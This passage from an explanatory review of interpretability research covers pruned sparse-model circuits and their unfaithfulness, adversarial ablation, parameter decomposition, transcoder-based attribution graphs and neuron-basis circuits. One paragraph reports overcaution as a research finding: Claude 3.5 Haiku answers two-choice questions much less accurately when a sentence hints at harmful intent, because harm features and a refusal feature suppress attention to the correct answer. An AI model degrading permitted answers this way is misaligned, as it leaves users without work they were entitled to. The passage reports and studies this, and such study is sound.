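To get such a simple bracket circuit, the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on random inputs was a much harder test than replacing them with their average values.

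Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, which makes them impractical as replacements. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single quotes and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. This suggests that the sparse model's variable has a counterpart in the dense model, but it doesn't show that the dense model computes that counterpart in the same way.

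### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (February 2026) reported a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with a mixed result on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they matched what the intact models do and found four kinds of mismatch.

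In an ordinary pronoun task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and uses "he" after a male name. In a nonsense version, the right answer is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes the ordinary task took, but still very few for a rule the model had no reason to learn. The result resembles the parasite features that made a subject's gender control the number of an English verb. In both cases the model does distinguish the names, and the researcher's procedure connects that distinction to an unrelated output.

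Another circuit lost an attention pattern when it was pruned. The intact model chooses between "he" and "she" using a head that attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for that head's queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so averaging them over the whole sentence gave a usable signal about the name. Someone reading the diagram would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name, which is false of the intact model.

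Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. One node in the pruned model distinguished questions from statements, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node had negative activations on female names in the pruned model but positive activations on male names in the intact model. A label based on the pruned activations would be wrong for the intact model, which the circuit is supposed to explain.

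The fourth mismatch appeared on new inputs. The task was a simplified version of indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer every time:

| Prompt | Correct | Use the first person's gender | Use the opposite of the second person's gender |
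|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |

Drori pruned one model 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on prompts like the last one. The intact model gave it 81% on average, so the model can't mainly be using the second rule. These circuits gave the right output on all the data used to find them but implemented the wrong algorithm. All the runs used the same search settings, so the proportion of bad circuits might differ with other settings.

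### Deletions that cancel

A commenter on Drori's post who works on a related method suggested that, in a large network, a search can produce such circuits by deleting sets of important nodes whose effects cancel in a way that gives the desired answer.

Suppose three nodes affect the score for "her" over "him" on some prompt. Node A adds 2, node B adds 3, and node C subtracts 3. The model outputs "her" if the total is positive.

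| Deleted nodes | Score for "her" over "him" |
|---|---|
| none | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| B only | −1 |
| C only | 5 |

If the effects of nodes B and C cancel out, a search that minimizes the number of nodes will delete both and report the remaining node, A, as the circuit. This circuit scores perfectly, but the intact model uses B and C, and deleting B alone would change its answer.

Gao and colleagues considered the risk that average values put the model into an unnatural state. They argued that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This argument is plausible for a set of deletions chosen in advance, but less convincing for a search that tries many combinations and keeps the best, because the search will find the rare combinations that help.

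### A small signal made large

Drori found that layer normalisation can also make a pruned circuit perform misleadingly well. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the activations in the residual stream by their overall size. Deleting most of the nodes reduces that size, so the remaining activations are scaled up more.

Suppose that ten nodes in the intact model each contribute 1 towards "she", and that the overall size of the activations is 20. After normalisation, the signal for "she" is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and the overall size falls to 2, the signal is 1/2, still 0.5, so one node appears to produce the signal that ten nodes produced in the intact model.

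To prevent this, Drori ran the intact model first and made the pruned one divide by the same numbers. In the example, the single node's signal would then be only 1/20. As expected, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. They did better on the same-gender prompts in Drori's larger model but worse in the smaller one. Drori found the worse result surprising and thought it might be due to lucky or unlucky search settings. Fixing the normalisation removes one way for the search to go wrong, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds the model's own algorithm.

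### How far the criticism reaches

In the original experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced deleted activations with averages. Drori set them to zero instead, because that usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter on the post was surprised, having generally found the opposite. Drori later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

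The four mismatches show that a low loss and a small, readable diagram aren't enough to establish that the quotation-mark circuit is right, though they don't show that it is wrong. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it predicted how the unpruned model would fail on new inputs. Many of Drori's circuits failed this kind of test.

Drori also stresses that the results count against the pruning algorithm, not against training sparse models. A model with few weights may still be easier to understand once researchers have a better way to find its circuits. Drori would first choose a good measure of faithfulness, then change the pruning to satisfy it, and only then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

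Choosing the measure is difficult. Drori counted how many of a model's 20 most important nodes, ranked by ablating one node at a time, appeared in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspected that they mostly keep other activations within their normal range. A circuit that leaves out nodes like these may still be right about the algorithm.

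### Letting an adversary choose

The commenter who described the cancelling deletions also proposed a remedy. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary deletes whichever combination of the others raises the loss most and leaves the rest running. In the three-node example, the adversary would delete B and leave C. The answer would change, so the researcher could no longer call both nodes irrelevant. According to the commenter, this adversarial test also makes it unnecessary to fix the normalisation.

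If the adversary can choose a new combination for every input, it may break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs.

The idea comes from parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. This gives researchers candidates for the parts of a dense network without assuming that its neurons or heads are the right ones.

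Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added the adversary and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, apart from a small remainder. A piece u_c v_cᵀ reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. For each input, a separate network estimates the importance g_c of every piece, from 0 to 1. The researchers then replace the matrix with

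W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1.

A piece with an importance of 1 must be kept, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of the numbers m_c, not only when all the unimportant pieces are removed together. It isn't possible to test every choice, so training uses random choices and choices that an adversary optimises to change the output as much as possible.

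The decomposition contained about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 were necessary at each word position. In one attention layer, a piece of the query matrix that is active on some forms of "to be" combines with a piece of the key matrix to detect "it" together with one of those forms. This begins to describe how parts work together inside attention, which a graph of whole heads does not show.

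The decomposition is far from exact. When the researchers kept only the pieces with some importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the original model's level after 12% of its training. Stronger adversarial search also broke the decomposition, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness necessarily desirable, but these figures make it hard to say that the supposedly unimportant pieces are unimportant in every combination. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

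In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which pieces a particular output depends on. They think this casts some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods, which use random replacements or delete as many nodes as they can. Drori's results also suggest some doubt about the subnetworks found by deleting as many nodes as possible.

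### When does a single weight matter?

A circuit describes what a part of a model does in one task, but the same part may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tried to describe what individual weights do across text resembling the model's full training data.

They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. One such function is true whenever the current word is "import" or "from". To test a function f, the researchers restore the weight only where f is true and calculate

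recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_∅ − L_0),

where L_0 is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight restored where f is true. They also restore the weight only where f is false and call the corresponding figure the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

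For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where f is true leaves an increase of 1, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 8, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. The description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes descriptions that score well by covering nearly every position.

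The table gives the share of nonzero weights in the MLP layers whose descriptions passed on new text. In the last column, passing requires a reliably good average over ten separate samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

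This is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to describe, and the evidence doesn't depend on a pruning algorithm. The exact percentages are less meaningful, since they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions. Even in the best sparse model, most nonzero weights had no reliable description.

In the quotation-mark study, the score for one weight depended heavily on which functions were allowed as descriptions. The weight makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When the functions could use only the current word or symbol, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when they could also use the eight preceding words or symbols.

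Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their method finds when a weight matters, not what it computes. Combining the descriptions of a neuron's incoming weights with the weights' signs can reveal more. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Among its 20 strongest incoming weights, six positive ones matter on such verbs, three negative ones matter mainly on verbs of thought, such as "believed", and another negative one matters mainly on "would" and "could". The neuron therefore seems to separate verbs of speech from similar verbs by adding evidence for speech and subtracting evidence for the others. However, some of these descriptions, including the one for "would" and "could", did not pass the test individually.

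## Attribution graphs built from replacement models

Training a model with few weights makes its neurons easier to read, but it doesn't explain the dense models that people already use. Researchers can instead keep an existing model and train a more readable imitation of its MLP layers. They trace the computation through the imitation on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. Each edge shows how much one part contributed to another during an ordinary run, whereas an edge in an ablation graph shows how much the output changed when someone interfered with a connection. Researchers then check the attribution graph by intervening on the original model.

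The replacement model imitates a layer with a transcoder, which takes the layer's input and predicts its output. The transcoder's features therefore stand in for the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which only describe a layer's activations.

### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version developed at Anthropic. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

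a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)  
ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

JumpReLU sets an activation to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the sum of the error in ŷ and a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word position.

Swapping these features in for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. These error terms make the outputs match exactly, so the match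 is no evidence that the features are right.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is then

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. The contributions to a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. Contributions of 3, 2 and −1, for example, give 4, and the minus sign identifies a feature that works against t. The full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it, usually removing nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the features by looking at the text that activates them and the words they promote, and group similar features together.

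### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. On one path in its graph, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes features for sums that end in 5. Other paths deal with the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for a sum near 92. Later features combine the two results to get 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path needs its middle step. Before the threshold, a feature that receives the two numbers directly has an activation f(x, y) that is just a part due to x plus a part due to y. Therefore

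f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both pairs on the left, but then at least one pair on the right would also activate it, although those sums are 4 and 6. No single feature can detect the sum in one step, so the model first needs features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in the original model, keeping its attention patterns fixed. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule about what happens when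 one of them fails.

The test was also fairly lenient. The researchers usually perturbed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their more systematic checks had mixed results. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much more over many layers.

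Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability work, reports that several groups have since built attribution graphs for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

### Labels, and what the graph leaves out

The addition graph comes much closer to articulation than the 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit. It shows named intermediate results and the sign and size of each contribution, so a reader can work out why the answer is 95. But this explanation depends on the features being labelled correctly. For addition, the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found several mislabelled. Based on ordinary text, they had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it was a "6 plus 9" feature, which is a different step of the algorithm. No such complete check exists for a feature that seems to concern,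 say, refusing a request.

Because the method copies the attention patterns, it doesn't explain them. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". That step is central to induction heads, which researchers had already explained by other means. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph likewise leads back to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

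Later work has begun to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly. Adding a sentence that suggested the user would do harm with the answer lowered accuracy to 48.1%. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer, and suppressing that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaces both the MLPs and the attention layers of GPT-2 with transcoders, so that the graph can include the features that determine where attention goes.

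The graphs also don't explain error terms, even though these feed into other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature.

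A graph covers one prompt, and its features may not recur on the next. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Addition was an exception, because the weights between features formed a pattern that held across problems. For example, "7 plus 8" also promoted sums that end in 5.

### Two steps drawn as one

A replacement model can produce the right values by the wrong method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Olah trained an ordinary, single-layer transcoder on random lists, about 5% of which were the same list of three 1s followed by 0s. The transcoder learned a special feature for that list. The network has no such special treatment, but training penalized active features, and using one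 feature incurred a smaller penalty than using three. If the first 1 is lowered to 0.9, the network lowers only the first output, whereas the transcoder's special feature lowers all three. Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed that cross-layer transcoders can also hide interactions between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but it hid how Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other.

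*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a network whose algorithm the researchers wrote themselves. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the pairs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)  
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

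If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for g and h. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Single-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every value on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote the final answer directly. Its graph therefore has arrows from the inputs to i and none from e, f, g or h to i.

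A single intervention exposes the error. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e, g and i are all 1. If a researcher sets e to 0, the real network computes i as ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but according to the cross-layer graph, i should stay at 1.

The mistake follows from how training penalizes features. The penalty depends on the overall length of a feature's output weights across all layers. Ignoring the penalty's upper limit, a feature that writes with strength 1 to each of n layers incurs a penalty of √n, while n separate features that each write to one layer with the same strength incur a total of n. For two layers, that is 1.41 against 2. Letting an active feature also write the results of later steps therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features, so training favours a lookup table in the first layers over a faithful copy of the sequence.

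The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in all layers. In the graphs for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, almost all cross-layer contributions came from the first two layers.

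The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma recites a software licence that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the single-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for selling. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and looks like pure memorisation. The interventions support the single-layer account, at least for the verb features. But the researchers say the model may use a lookup table here, in which case the single-layer transcoders would have added structure that the model lacks.

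### Large weights that do no good

A graph for one prompt can't show the algorithm a model uses on all prompts. Ideally, we could read that algorithm from the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues chose single prompts partly because so many of those weights looked meaningless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains where such weights come from and how to recognise them.

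Their model has one layer and 2.9 million weights. All its word fragments and features interact through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so unrelated ones can't all be kept separate. Written out as direct connections, the model has about 331 million weights, many of them by-products of this crowding. For example, the strongest direct connection from the fragment "IN" to any next fragment favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

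Turner and colleagues measure two properties of a connection. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions. If a lists the amounts it adds to the scores of possible next fragments, and p their predicted probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a),

with the average taken over text. Suppose one connection adds 5 to a fragment with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to a fragment with a probability of 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.001 and the second about 0.1, although the first connection is five times as strong. The other property, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when the researchers ablate the connection. It is negative if the model does better without the connection.

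The connection from "IN" to "utions" has an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than that of the best connections from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. Sorting by effectiveness instead of strength brings up plausible endings in capital letters, including the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". Strength isn't always misleading, since the strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text were helpful ones to pieces of Chinese characters.

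Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective connections are helpful, but those in the middle of the range are a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from around 3.3, but left roughly 100 million connections. In a random sample, 47.6% were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference probably wouldn't make the description short. Turner and colleagues think researchers need a different set of features.

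Interference also makes it harder to say what a faithful account of the computation should include. The unaltered model adds to the score for "utions" after "IN", and an ablation confirms that this affects its predictions, yet the connection serves no purpose. A description of every step the model performs has to include it, but there is reason to leave it out when describing the algorithm that training was approximating, much as one might prefer the simple XNOR rule to a longer rule that includes the network's mistakes.

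### Graphs of the model's own neurons

If a transcoder can add steps to the model's computation or omit them, the obvious alternative is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. Researchers had given up on this because each neuron seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. In the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, graphs of highly active neurons did worse than graphs from either kind of transcoder.

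Several results from 2026 strengthen the case for using neurons as the units of a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits with gradients and find that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In a task where the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer.

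Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel, so it can seem to mix unrelated concepts if judged only by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

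*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers should study a network's own parts instead of a second model trained to approximate it. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports this with an experiment on a Qwen model. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for the same loss fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A neuron graph of a large model may therefore be more trustworthy than a transcoder graph but still too big to follow.

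Using neurons removes the risk that the replacement model works differently from the original. But it doesn't explain attention, and someone still has to find out what each neuron computes. Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, now gives such work lower priority. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift from trying to decompose models completely to research that could help with safety within 18 months.

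### One message, three predictions

When one part of a model passes information to another, attribution graphs with fixed attention can't show which of the two does the computing. Attention is central to that question. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, November 2026) presents a test for it. He and Wu's interest comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. The test concerns only whether and how a model uses what its workspace broadcasts.

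Suppose one module of a model stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. When asked where the football is, the model outputs "room", but it fails if researchers cut the channel between the modules. The channel may have carried "Jeff", whose location the second module then looked up, or it may have carried "room" because some part of the model had already found the answer. Accuracy and ablation results can't distinguish these cases.

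He and Wu use an interchange intervention, which replaces the first module's message with its message from another input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer should still be "room". If it relays an answer found elsewhere, the answer should be "kitchen". If it combines the message with its own information, it should look up Bill and output "hospital". He and Wu selected test cases by a rule that requires the three answers to differ, without looking at the model's outputs. For the main models, they also decided in advance where to intervene and how to score the results.

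They first tried the test on small networks they built to relay or combine, and it classified every case correctly. The table gives the results for these networks and for trained models with a workspace.

| Model | What the answers indicated | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks built to relay | relaying | 2,048 of 2,048 |
| Two networks built to combine | combining | 2,048 of 2,048 |
| Four main models, with separate memories | combining | 1,990 of 2,048 |
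| Sender reads both memories, receiver's records scrambled in training | relaying | 511 of 512 |
| The same design, records left intact | combining | 512 of 512 |
| Two models in which one module reads everything | ignoring | 2,048 of 2,048 |

The fourth and fifth models in the table have the same architecture, and each answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly but failed without the workspace. An ordinary interchange intervention, for which the expected answer is the same for relaying and combining, also gave identical results for both. Only the three-way test showed that they divide the work differently.

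He and Wu then examined how the message acts in the four main models. When they left the swapped message in place but restored the original queries that the second module uses to search its memory, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the changed queries, the model gave the same answer as after the full swap, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore works by changing which record the second module looks up, which is the kind of step that an attribution graph leaves out.

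The test can also detect a route that seems unimportant under ablation. In two models with a second channel between the modules, zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 and 6, because the other channel could take over. Swapping the message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones that combining predicts.

Most of this evidence comes from small models designed so that researchers could list every route between modules. He and Wu also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary pretrained language model, at a point where it produces a name and later looks that name up in a table of codes. When they swapped the representation of the name, 71 of 128 answers fit combining, up from 12. In 70 of the 72 cases where the answer changed, restoring or installing the attention to the table had the predicted effect, compared with 2 of 72 for random changes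 to attention. This is good evidence for one step at a place the researchers already knew about, but the swap failed to produce the predicted answer in 57 of the 128 cases.
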